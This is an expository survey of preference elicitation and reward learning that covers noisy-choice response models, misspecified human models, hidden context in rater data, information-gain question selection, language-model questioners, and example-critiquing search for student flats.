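If a robot gains 5 points for entering a hallway and loses 5 for leaving it, the bonus and penalty cancel out. More generally, a designer can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. The added terms cancel from one move to the next, so they never change which behaviour is best. A learner that gets them wrong can still find the best behaviour, so the error doesn't matter if that is its only task.

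A system can learn more from answers with errors than from answers without them. Suppose a user's utilities for A, B and C are either 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 1 and 0. If she never makes mistakes, she gives the same answers in both cases. But the system may have to choose between giving her B and tossing a coin between A and C, which is worth 1.5 to her on average. B is better for her in the first case, and the coin toss is better in the second. If her errors follow the formula with β = 1, she picks A over B 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so the system can tell the cases apart.

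As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If the user makes mistakes equally often on every pair because she is tired, her error rate doesn't show how close the options are. A system that relies on the formula will still infer a small utility gap from the errors. It may rank the options correctly but misjudge how strongly she prefers one to another, and so choose the wrong gamble for her.

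Data that is sufficient in one environment may not be in another. Suppose a courier regularly takes a road that is jammed half the time. Her choices can show that the road is worth an average of 5 to her, but not whether it is worth 10 when clear and 0 when jammed, or 5 either way. The average is the same in both cases as long as jams stay equally common. If roadworks cause jams 90 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1 in the first case and stays at 5 in the second.

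Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can take any value for actions whose chances of leading to each outcome have changed. The result covers demonstrations and any other data that depends only on the expected value of actions. It would not apply if the learner had asked the courier to compare a clear journey with a jammed one. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most kinds of data they studied leave similar gaps when collected in only one.

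### How wrong the response model can be

No response model will match people exactly, so it matters how quickly the learner's conclusions get worse as the model becomes less accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for learners that watch demonstrations. Such a learner assumes a model of how a person's goal produces her actions, then picks the goal that makes the observed actions most probable.

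Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred goal badly wrong. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person's goal favours numbers near 0, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so narrow, her overall behaviour almost matches the model's predictions. But if the one action the learner sees falls inside it, the learner concludes that her goal favours numbers near 1. The same construction works for any task with a continuous range of actions, however small the error in the model. But it requires the person to be irrational at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

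They also prove a more encouraging result, which requires behaviour to respond smoothly to the goal. Roughly, if changing the goal in one direction has started to make an action less likely, changing it further in that direction must not make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the response model,

where the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the goal. If people with different goals act almost alike, c is small and the bound allows large mistakes.

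The user who favours the first option on the page behaves in much this way. A bias of 0.1 shifts the system's estimate of the utility gap by 0.1, which cannot reverse a gap of 1. Her bias of 2 was large enough to cause the wrong choice. A small steady bias can reverse only a small gap, so any wrong choice it causes is only slightly worse for her than the right one.

Hong and colleagues tested the encouraging result with simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about immediate rewards, and found no sudden jumps in error. They then recruited ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had a learner infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the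 players from near-perfect play to an imitation of how the ten actually played.

This test was easy because the learner had to infer only one number. The theory also assumes that a correct response model would identify the goal, so it does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a disastrous result without knowing it.

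In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person is noisily rational harmed the inference of preferences far more than the person's irrationality did. For instance, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

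Even a modest share of mistaken answers can greatly reduce a learner's success if it has little other information. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button from comparisons that a program supplied. After training with a standard method, the arm pressed the button in 16 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of the answers were mistaken, and in only 2 per cent when 15 per cent were mistaken. The researchers then gave the learner a rough hand-written reward, based on distances between the gripper, the object and the target, and used the comparisons only to correct it. Success rose to 99 per cent and 46 per cent respectively. The comparisons could also correct a bad initial reward. In a test on door unlocking or on the same button task, the method still reached 100 per cent success after the researchers reversed the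 hand-written reward.

### What people judge when they compare behaviour

A system that uses the formula also has to decide what the utilities in it measure. In robotics, people often compare two short clips of behaviour, and most researchers have assumed that a clip's utility is the sum of the rewards the robot collects in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. When nothing depends on chance, they calculate the regret of a clip as

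regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward that the robot could still collect from a given position. They then put the difference in regret into the noisy-choice formula in place of the difference in summed rewards.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

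The standard model scores each clip by summing its rewards, which can give the worse clip the higher score. A car speeding towards a wall has lost no reward yet, while a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has lost some, so the car about to crash scores higher.

Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid world. They found that the regret model predicted these comparisons better and produced behaviour that better matched what people wanted. However, the model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Someone who cannot play chess may prefer a clip in which a player captures a queen, even if the capture loses the game.

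People may also adapt to the questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people or changing the question wording would bring their answers closer to a chosen response model. Both could, although the effect of wording was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. A designer can therefore improve the fit by changing the questions as well as the model. But a better fit shows only that people answer as the model predicts, and they could be following instructions instead of expressing what they want.

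The display can influence answers in a similar way. When Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a robot opening a window, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide. Answers that agreed with the totals would not show how the volunteers judge clips without seeing the totals.

The choice between summed rewards and regret usually matters less for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that most developers treat a whole reply as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the two.

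### Hidden reasons behind the answers

A rater's answers may also depend on something that the learner does not see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It could be who is answering, what day it is, or whether the instructions told the rater to look for helpful replies or harmless ones. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from students' comparisons whether to mention the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose the students' utilities are these:

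| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Grant information has the higher average utility, but 80 per cent of the answers favour other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The comparisons record which option each student prefers, but not how much it matters to her. If students could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, the chatbot could average them and make the right choice. But people's numerical answers are distorted in other ways, as the experiments with prices for bets showed.

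Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers about evenly sampled pairs, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, so the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are in the set.

The same thing can happen with a single user whose mood varies. Suppose that on 55 per cent of evenings she ranks comedy first, drama second and documentaries last, and on the rest she ranks drama first, documentaries second and comedy last. Comedy wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Drama wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with comedy and all of its comparisons with documentaries, an average of 72.5 per cent, so the system ranks drama first. If the service drops documentaries, the system ranks comedy first, though her tastes have not changed. A system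 that had her mood as an input could recommend the genre she prefers each evening.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants comedy to come first can help it by claiming to prefer documentaries to drama, since this lowers the score of comedy's main rival.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the learner estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something hidden may be affecting the answers. They tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. The method detected the conflict, and when it favoured replies that scored well even at the low end of their range, it became much less likely to prefer replies that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its rules.

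Detecting disagreement is easier than working out who disagrees about what. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group. For example, half of one group might rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in another group all six possible rankings might be equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, so a learner given only anonymous comparisons cannot tell them apart, even though B is everyone's second choice in the first group and the last choice of a third of the second. Asking each person to rank all three replies would reveal the difference, and so would recording which answers came from the same person.

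## Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal much more than others, and users will answer only a few, so a system needs a rule for choosing which to ask. It can score each possible question by how much information the answer should add about the user, or by how much it should improve the recommendation.

### Learning more or deciding better

Expected information gain is the rule for learning about the user. It measures the system's uncertainty as entropy,

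H(u) = −Σ P(u) × log₂ P(u),

which is 0 when the system is sure which utility function the user has, and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The value of a question q is the average drop in entropy,

information gain = H(u) − Σ Pr(r | q) × H(u | r),

where the sum runs over the possible answers r, and H(u | r) is the uncertainty that remains after answer r. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, apply this rule to one question at a time.

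The alternative is the expected improvement in the final decision:

improvement = Σ Pr(r | q) × (best expected utility after r) − (best expected utility now).

This is the calculation that made the rating question worth 0.6 in the example with four cameras.

The two rules can choose different questions. Suppose a shop has two cameras left and three types of customer:

| | Street photographer (45%) | Portrait photographer (45%) | Diver (10%) | Average |
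|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard camera | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Waterproof camera | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |

A camera shop can ask "Do you mainly take portraits?" or "Will you use it under water?", and customers answer without errors. The portrait question has an information gain of 0.99 bits because it splits the customers almost in half. But the standard camera is the better recommendation after either answer, so asking the question doesn't raise expected utility. The water question has an information gain of only 0.47 bits, since most customers will say no. It raises expected utility from 6.3 to 7.3 because the shop can then recommend a camera worth 10 to divers and one worth 7 on average to everyone else.

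A shop that will make one sale from a known stock should therefore ask about water. A news site has more reason to use information gain, because it will recommend articles that have not been written yet and cannot tell which differences between readers will matter. A cautious designer might instead pick the question that most reduces the largest possible regret. All of these rules need a response model to predict the answers, so a bad model can lead to bad questions as well as bad interpretations of the answers.

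### Questions that are useful only together

Suppose an ordinary camera is worth 6 to everyone. A diving kit is worth 10 to customers who both dive and don't mind heavy equipment, and nothing to anyone else. Half of all customers dive, and half of divers and non-divers alike don't mind the weight. Before any questions, the kit is worth 2.5 on average. If a customer says she dives, it is worth 5, which is still less than 6. The same is true if she says only that she doesn't mind the weight. Neither question can change the recommendation by itself, so each has an expected improvement of zero. With both answers, the shop can sell the kit to the quarter of customers who want it, and average utility rises from 6 to 7. A system that considers one question at a time, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience of asking, would never ask the first question.

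Recorded preferences can show the same pattern. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to simulate a system that asks about some kinds and guesses the rest. They treated each person's top two as the kinds she likes. Each question lowered utility by 0.3, and each wrong guess lowered it by 1. Average utility did not rise above its starting level until the third question, and it peaked at the fourth, so a system that asked a question only if that question alone raised utility would have asked none.

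A system that chooses each question by information gain would not stop at zero questions in the diving example, where either question alone gains about 0.31 bits. But it can still choose a poor sequence if it doesn't account for how one answer affects the value of the next question. Planning ahead avoids this, but the computation required grows quickly. The system that Handa and colleagues built can choose among 990 comparisons, so there are about 970 million possible plans for just two questions if the second may depend on the first answer.

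### When a question is worth the effort

Answering takes time, and a user may reasonably prefer a decent guess to a long interview. In the main model that Park and colleagues propose, a user has n yes-or-no preferences and the system asks about k of them. It guesses the others and gets B wrong. Her utility is

U = n − k − B,

so answering a question costs her as much as one wrong guess. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each of a user's preferences has a probability p of differing from her group's. When p is low and the groups are equal in size, one answer can reveal most of what she wants. When p is close to one half, an answer about one preference says little about the others, and the system should not ask.

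Asking may also lower average utility if one group is much larger. Suppose users have six preferences, 90 per cent of them belong to the larger group, and everyone shares all of her group's preferences. If the system asks nothing and always guesses the majority's tastes, average utility is 5.4, but a tenth of users get nothing they want. Asking one question would identify every user's group and give everyone 5.

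A designer who gives more weight to the worst-off users may therefore want more questions. In the sushi data, the best number of questions rose from four to nine, and then to all ten, as Park and colleagues increased this weight. The result depends on the burden of asking, though. In their main model, extreme concern for the worst-off user leads to no questions, because asking about everything gives every user a utility of zero. Park and colleagues also assume that every user finds questions equally tiresome. They used recorded rankings instead of questioning people, so their study cannot show how many questions people would put up with.

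### Features missing from the list

No selection rule helps if the system leaves out a feature the user cares about. Suppose a shop's program describes cameras only by price and weight, and a customer wants an optical viewfinder, which only the shop's heavier cameras have. When the program shows her pairs of cameras at the same price, she picks the heavier one every time.

The program considers two hypotheses, that the user values the heavier camera in each pair by 1 more than the lighter one, or by 1 less. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, ten answers favoring the heavier camera raise the odds that she likes heavy cameras from even to 22,000 to 1. If the program then encounters a heavy camera without a viewfinder, it will confidently recommend it.

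Asking more questions about price and weight cannot correct this. The program would not ask about viewfinders under either selection rule, because none of its candidate utility functions depends on them and so, by its calculations, the answer would provide no information.

Sometimes the answers show that the program is missing something. If some light cameras also had viewfinders, the customer's choices would look erratic, and the program might detect that price and weight could not explain them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites earlier work on robots that detect human input their hypotheses cannot explain. But this customer's answers fit the wrong explanation perfectly, so the program cannot detect the error this way.

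The shop could ask whether she cares about anything else. This works for a viewfinder, because she knows she wants one, but users do not always know which features matter. In an example from *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a pregnant woman asks an AI assistant what to do about a headache. She needs to avoid ibuprofen but does not know that it could harm her fetus, so the assistant has to raise the subject.

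### Questions from language models

A language model can ask about features that no designer listed. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this generative active task elicitation (GATE). OpenAI's GPT-4 questions a person for five minutes, then predicts her answers to a set of test cases. It either invents examples for her to judge, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended questions, such as what her hobbies are and why she enjoys them.

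The researchers compared these methods with written descriptions, for which people had up to five minutes. For news articles they also tried having people label existing examples. They recruited 388 people, each of whom used one method in one domain and then answered the test cases herself. The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to her actual answers, with extra credit for improving quickly. Open-ended questions gave these results:

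| Domain | Test cases | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which news articles to read | 16 articles | Better than written descriptions and labelled examples |
| When it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations | About as good as written descriptions |
| Which strings look like valid email addresses | 54 strings | Better than written descriptions, but not significantly better than asking nothing |

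In the email task, only the invented examples led to significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made without asking any questions. That task also measures what people believe about a format more than what they want. Across the three domains, part of GATE's benefit was speed. After the full five minutes, it was still generally ahead of the other methods, but not always significantly. Participants found answering its questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

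GPT-4 chose these questions without calculating how much information each would provide. Handa and colleagues added that calculation in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate program keeps a range of possible weights for these features and selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then phrases the comparison as a question in everyday language, with an invented example for each option. The program uses the answer to update the weights with the noisy-choice formula.

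They tested OPEN and its alternatives on 255 people, in six groups of 39 to 48. After five minutes of questions, each person chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The score again rewarded quick improvement. When the separate program made the predictions, OPEN's questions led to better ones than comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself. The program also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. Predictions were significantly worse when people had to interpret the comparisons from a list of features, without GPT-4's wording.

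When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than OPEN's comparisons. The complete OPEN system still scored higher because its own program predicted better than GPT-4, but that program cannot use open-ended answers. A system that could combine open-ended questions with OPEN's method of prediction might do better than either.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN only on news recommendation, so there is no evidence that it would help with moral judgements or email addresses. Its ten features also stay fixed during the conversation. GPT-4's ranking of these features affects which questions OPEN asks. OPEN starts with a wider range of possible weights for features ranked highly, so questions about them are expected to reveal more. It is therefore less likely to ask early on about a feature ranked near the bottom.

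### A trained questioner that ignored the answers

A developer could instead train a language model to ask good questions by rewarding it when its final reply suits the user. Bose and colleagues tried this with simulated users on problems in medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense. Each problem had the same solution for everyone, but users wanted it explained in different ways. There were 20 to 30 possible preferences for each problem, and a user typically cared about only two to four of them. The model could ask five questions.

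On the mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions. In the other domains, different answers to a question changed the model's next question only 21 to 28 per cent of the time. In one example, one user wanted a conversational explanation of why someone might walk to work, and another rejected a conversational tone. The model then asked both about academic citations, which neither cared about.

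Bose and colleagues attribute models' reliance on a fixed list of questions to the training signal. The model receives a single score after asking all its questions, so it has to learn which of them helped. A fixed list that suits many users is easier to learn than a different follow-up for each answer.

Their alternative, Pep, first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each answer from a new user, it uses Bayes' rule to update its predictions for all her preferences, including those it hasn't asked about. It then asks about the preference with the highest information gain or, in some domains, the one it predicts with least certainty. In the same example, Pep asked the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions. Across the four domains, its next question depended on the user's answer 39 to 62 per cent of the time.

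An AI judge scored the replies on a scale where 0 is a reply written without any information about the user's preferences and 100 is one written with her full profile:

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asks questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Trained model asks questions | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| No questions, average preferences | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
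| Pep | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Pep did better than the trained model in all four domains, but using the average user's preferences also beat the trained model in three of them. Pep's advantage over asking nothing was only 4 to 6 points, so most of its score came from knowing what people generally want.

Choosing the questions carefully added even less. After five questions, Pep had closed 24 per cent of the gap between using average preferences and knowing the full profile. With randomly chosen questions it closed 21 per cent, and one more random question made up the difference. Adapting to the answers doesn't guarantee a good result either. Another language model, CollabLLM, changed its follow-up 75 per cent of the time in the social domain but scored only 25, because it asked about general topics such as the user's background.

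These simulated users had fixed profiles and answered from a predefined list of preferences. Real users may give inconsistent answers or want something that isn't on the list. They may also form a preference because of the question, which a fixed profile rules out.

### Whether questions lead the answer

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the proportion of people who said yes after answering questions with the proportion who said yes after writing a description. The proportions were similar, so they concluded that the questions had not shifted preferences. But the proportions could also be similar if the questions moved some people toward yes and others toward no, and writing a description may also influence what people think. Participants reported that the questions raised points they had not anticipated.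 This could help someone reach a considered preference, or lead her to give too much weight to whatever GPT-4 happened to mention.

An explanation can direct a user's attention more strongly. Merker and colleagues studied a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee from human demonstrations. A person may carefully keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot identifies from the demonstrations which features the person taught badly. It discards its estimates for those features, keeps the rest, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in the badly taught features. It can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those.

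With simulated users on two carrying tasks, discarding the bad estimates improved the robot's learned behaviour by 13 per cent after five comparisons and 11 per cent after ten, relative to a standard method. In a later test with 12 people, using simulated robot movements, each of the two changes significantly improved what the robot learned from ten comparisons, and they worked especially well together.

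However, the researchers had told these participants what the robot should do, including staying away from the laptop and from people. The study shows that an explanation can help people apply preferences they have been given, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would change their own preferences. In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it perform worse. If a user considers only the distance to people, the robot cannot learn from her answers how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One of the 12 participants was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot mentioned, and another preferred to balance the features herself.

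The response format can affect answers even without an explanation. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six formats in an experiment they had written up in 2022. A program repeatedly adjusted a text summary or the colours of a photograph in response to a person's feedback. People rated one version at a time, chose between two, rated several, or ranked several. Those who ranked versions did so either without ties, with ties, or in a format that also let them show how far apart the versions were in quality. The researchers excluded responses that failed their quality checks, which left 360 of the 635 participants in the analysis.

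People who rated one version at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two or rated several. Longer lists took more time per round, but ranking several versions with ties took no longer per version than choosing between two. Ou and colleagues recommend rankings that show distances, which they say produced higher utility than every other format in both tasks. Their figures support this for photographs, but for summaries the figures show no significant difference between the three kinds of ranking and appear to favour choosing between two. Much of this utility was the program's own estimate from people's answers, so a high value does not prove that people got the version they would have liked best.

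The format also affected how people said they had no preference. In the summary task, people who were not allowed to rank two versions as equal ticked "I don't know" more often than those who were. Some of them may have known that they liked both versions equally. The program that learned from choices and rankings discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers, so it could not learn from them that two versions were equally good.

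## How a user-guided search stops at a local optimum

In example-critiquing, the user looks at real options and decides which features to bring up, so she can mention some that the system would never have asked about. But only her criticisms direct the search, and she may stop too early.

### A student looks for a flat

Viappiani and colleagues explain the method with the example of a student choosing among seven places to live. She wants low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than 10 minutes to the university. The last column of the table adds illustrative utilities. A place gets 3 points if it is unfurnished and 3 if it is less than 10 minutes away, and loses 1 point for every 100 francs of rent above 400.

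| Option | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | −1 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 4 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0.5 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 2 |

Option 4 is the best compromise for her, but at first she tells the tool only that she wants low rent, so it shows her option 1.

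The simplest tools keep no record of the user's criticisms. They look for options that fix her latest complaint and show the one most similar to the current option. She complains that option 1 is furnished, and the tool shows option 3. She says option 3 is too far away, and the tool shows option 7. She says option 7 is too expensive, and the tool goes back to option 3. She can repeat the last two complaints forever without seeing option 4.

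The loop depends partly on how the tool measures similarity. Option 4 has the same rent as option 3, but the tool rates option 7 as more similar to option 3 because both are apartments. A tool that gave more weight to rent would have found option 4. The loop also depends on what the tool stores, since it could return to option 3 only because it had not kept a record that she rejected that option as too far away.

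A tool with a preference model adds each criticism to a list and ranks all the options by the whole list. When the student asks for an unfurnished place, options 3 and 4 tie for first, and the tool shows option 3. When she asks for a journey of under 10 minutes, it shows option 4. According to Viappiani and colleagues, a user who has stated all her preferences can always identify her best option, although in harder cases she may also need to say how she would trade one preference against another.

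These tools give preferences standard weights that do not fit everyone, so they show several top candidates and let the user pick. If the errors in the weights are limited, the chance that the user's best option is among the candidates does not depend on the size of the catalogue. This chance falls quickly as the number of preferences grows, but most shoppers state only a few.

### Asking for the wrong thing

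A search that uses a preference model can still go wrong if the user states a preference she doesn't have. Suppose the tool starts by asking the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind which, but she wants an unfurnished place and expects apartments to be unfurnished, so she asks for an apartment. Decision analysts call getting an apartment a means objective here, a stand-in for what she wants. Shoppers do the same when they ask for a brand with a good reputation because the form has no box for quality.

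All three apartments in the list are unfurnished, as the student believes, but so is option 4, a studio. If the tool gives 3 points to apartments instead of to unfurnished places, it ranks option 3 first. Once she adds the 10-minute limit, it ranks option 7 first with 2 points, while option 4 gets 1. She then pays 800 francs for a place worth 2 points to her, when she could have paid 600 for one worth 4.

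To avoid this, Viappiani and colleagues let users state preferences about any feature, in any order, and change or withdraw them later. The student can then ask for an unfurnished place directly. But nothing prompts her to mention a preference that hasn't occurred to her.

### Why the user stops

*The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) compares example-critiquing to hill-climbing, a search method that keeps moving as long as each step improves the result. Stating a preference takes effort (two selections and two clicks in the paper's prototype), so a user states one only when she expects it to bring up a better option. She stops when the options on the screen no longer lead her to expect an improvement, which may leave her at a local optimum.

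For example, a shopper asks for a cheap laptop, and every model the tool shows her weighs about 3 kilograms. She compares these models with each other and never thinks to ask for a lighter one. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, which here means judging products against the ones the tool has already shown her.

The student could get stuck in the same way. If the tool shows her the two cheapest options, she sees two furnished rooms, both at least 17 minutes away. She may conclude that this is what a low rent buys and take option 1, which is worth 4 less to her than option 4, even though everything she told the tool was true. Showing her more candidates may not help much in a large catalogue, because the tool would choose them all for their low rent.

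The researchers examined logs of 100 sessions with their housing tools to see how people state preferences. In 79 per cent of the cases where a user stated a new preference, at least one option on the screen already satisfied it, fully or in part. They take this as evidence that people state preferences when they see that something better is possible. But the tools showed six places at a time, and at least one of six will often satisfy an ordinary preference by chance. A student working through a list she had made beforehand could therefore produce a similar figure. The proportion was also not significantly higher when the tool included options chosen to prompt new preferences.

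### Choosing suggestions by looking ahead

A tool can show such options, called suggestions, alongside its best candidates. Earlier tools chose suggestions that had extreme features or were as different as possible from the candidates. In the student's case, option 6 is the closest to the university, but it costs 700 francs and is furnished, so it makes a short journey look expensive. Option 5 differs from option 1 in every feature, but it does little to make any of those features appealing. Option 3 is a cheaper unfurnished apartment, and option 2 is a cheaper place 32 minutes away.

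Viappiani and colleagues instead propose the look-ahead principle, which is to suggest options that are not the best now but probably would be if the user added one more preference. They apply it using dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. When the student has asked only for a low rent, options 1 and 2 dominate option 4 because they are cheaper. Option 4 stops being dominated only if a new preference favours it over both.

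For each feature i that the user has not mentioned, let Pᵢ be the probability that she has a preference about it, and δᵢ the probability that this preference would favour the option over everything that dominates it. Then

probability of becoming optimal = 1 − Π (1 − Pᵢδᵢ),

where the product runs over the unmentioned features, and "optimal" means that no other option dominates it. In the example, every Pᵢ is 0.5.

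Option 4 differs from both rooms in type and in being unfurnished. A preference about either feature is assumed equally likely to go either way, so δ is 0.5 for both. Option 4 is also 12 minutes closer than option 1, the nearer of the two rooms. Distances in the list cover a range of 30 minutes, so a randomly chosen limit would fall between the two with probability 12/30. The tool halves this because it does not assume that she wants to be close, which makes δ = 0.2. The score for option 4 is therefore

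1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.25) = 0.494.

Option 3 is only 3 minutes closer than option 1, so its δ for distance is 0.05 and its score is 0.451. Option 2 scores 0.125, option 6 scores 0.025, and options 5 and 7 score zero. The tool would suggest option 4, which is the student's best choice, even though she has not yet told it that she cares about furniture or distance.

The scores depend on the assumptions. If she were equally likely to favour any of the three types, δ for type would be one third and the scores would fall to about 0.44 and 0.39, but option 4 would still come first. A simpler version of the method, which only counts how many options dominate each one, does worse here. It suggests option 2, which is the same as option 1 except that it is more expensive and further away.

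The researchers compared these methods with simulated users who saw five suggestions at a time. In one test, each user had nine preferences about randomly generated options, and the tool discovered these proportions of them:

| How the tool chose suggestions | 50 options | 200 options |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 5% |
| Extreme features | 50% | 22% |
| Most diverse | 56% | 54% |
| Fewest dominating options | 89% | 86% |
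| Highest probability of becoming optimal | 93% | 93% |

Random and extreme suggestions became much less useful as the catalogue grew. In another test with 160 real student flats, the probability method was again the best, and diverse suggestions did about as well as counting. The researchers think diverse suggestions did worse with the random options because the features of those options were less correlated, which made the suggestions too scattered.

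These results favour the look-ahead principle partly because the simulated users were designed to behave as it assumes. The session logs give this assumption some support. Among the preferences that a displayed option already satisfied, 49 per cent also meant that a displayed option was no longer dominated. This share was 60 per cent when suggestions were chosen by dominance and 47 per cent when there were no suggestions.

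### What happened with real students

Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions with FlatFinder, a website that listed student housing. One version showed six top candidates, while the other showed three candidates and three suggestions with a high probability of becoming optimal.

In the winter of 2004–2005, the researchers logged 63 active users, who each got either the version with suggestions or the one without. Users with suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for users without. The two groups went through about the same number of rounds, so the difference wasn't due to longer searches. But the researchers had no way to find out whether these users chose the right flat.

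They could check this in their supervised study with 40 students, which ended with a review of all 100 flats. Half of the students searched without suggestions and then with them, and the other half did the reverse. The proportion who had found their best flat was as follows:

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

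The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 78 per cent. This is a relative gain, as accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, from 45 to 80 per cent. The same students did the first and second searches being compared, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The other group's second search was no more accurate than its first, which is some evidence against that explanation. But these students had less room to improve, and they had already seen suggestions. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, where accuracy was 72 per cent with suggestions and 45 per cent without. That difference is large, but with so few students, one at least as large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The percentages 72 and 67 also can't come from a group of 20. They match 13 and 12 students out of 18, which would mean that accuracy fell by only one student.

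Students needed about four rounds with suggestions and six without, so the suggestions did not add work to the search. Even so, only 22 of the 40 students considered the version with suggestions more productive, while 13 preferred the version with more candidates.

The reason suggestions helped is less clear. The theory is that they prompt users to state more preferences, which leads to a better choice. Students stated an average of 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among students who missed their best flat in the first search, 83 per cent of those who then stated more preferences found it in the second, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. But many of the students who stated more preferences had also just been given suggestions, so this comparison does not separate the effect of stating more preferences from any other effect of the suggestions.

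A test of whether the extra preferences explained the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The researchers think that suggestions may lead people to state better preferences as well as more of them. A simpler possibility is that some students saw the flat they wanted among the suggestions and took it.

### Letting an optimiser explore

Suggestions still depend on the user to notice something and react to it. Alternatively, a program can decide what to try next and ask her only to judge the results. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this for things with adjustable settings, such as the colours of a photograph:

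1. The program shows the user a few widely spread settings and asks which she prefers.
2. It estimates the utility of every possible setting, with a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so it is most uncertain about those far from anything she has seen.
3. It picks the next settings to show her, favouring those with a high estimate or a wide margin.
4. She compares them, and the program updates its estimates and repeats the process.

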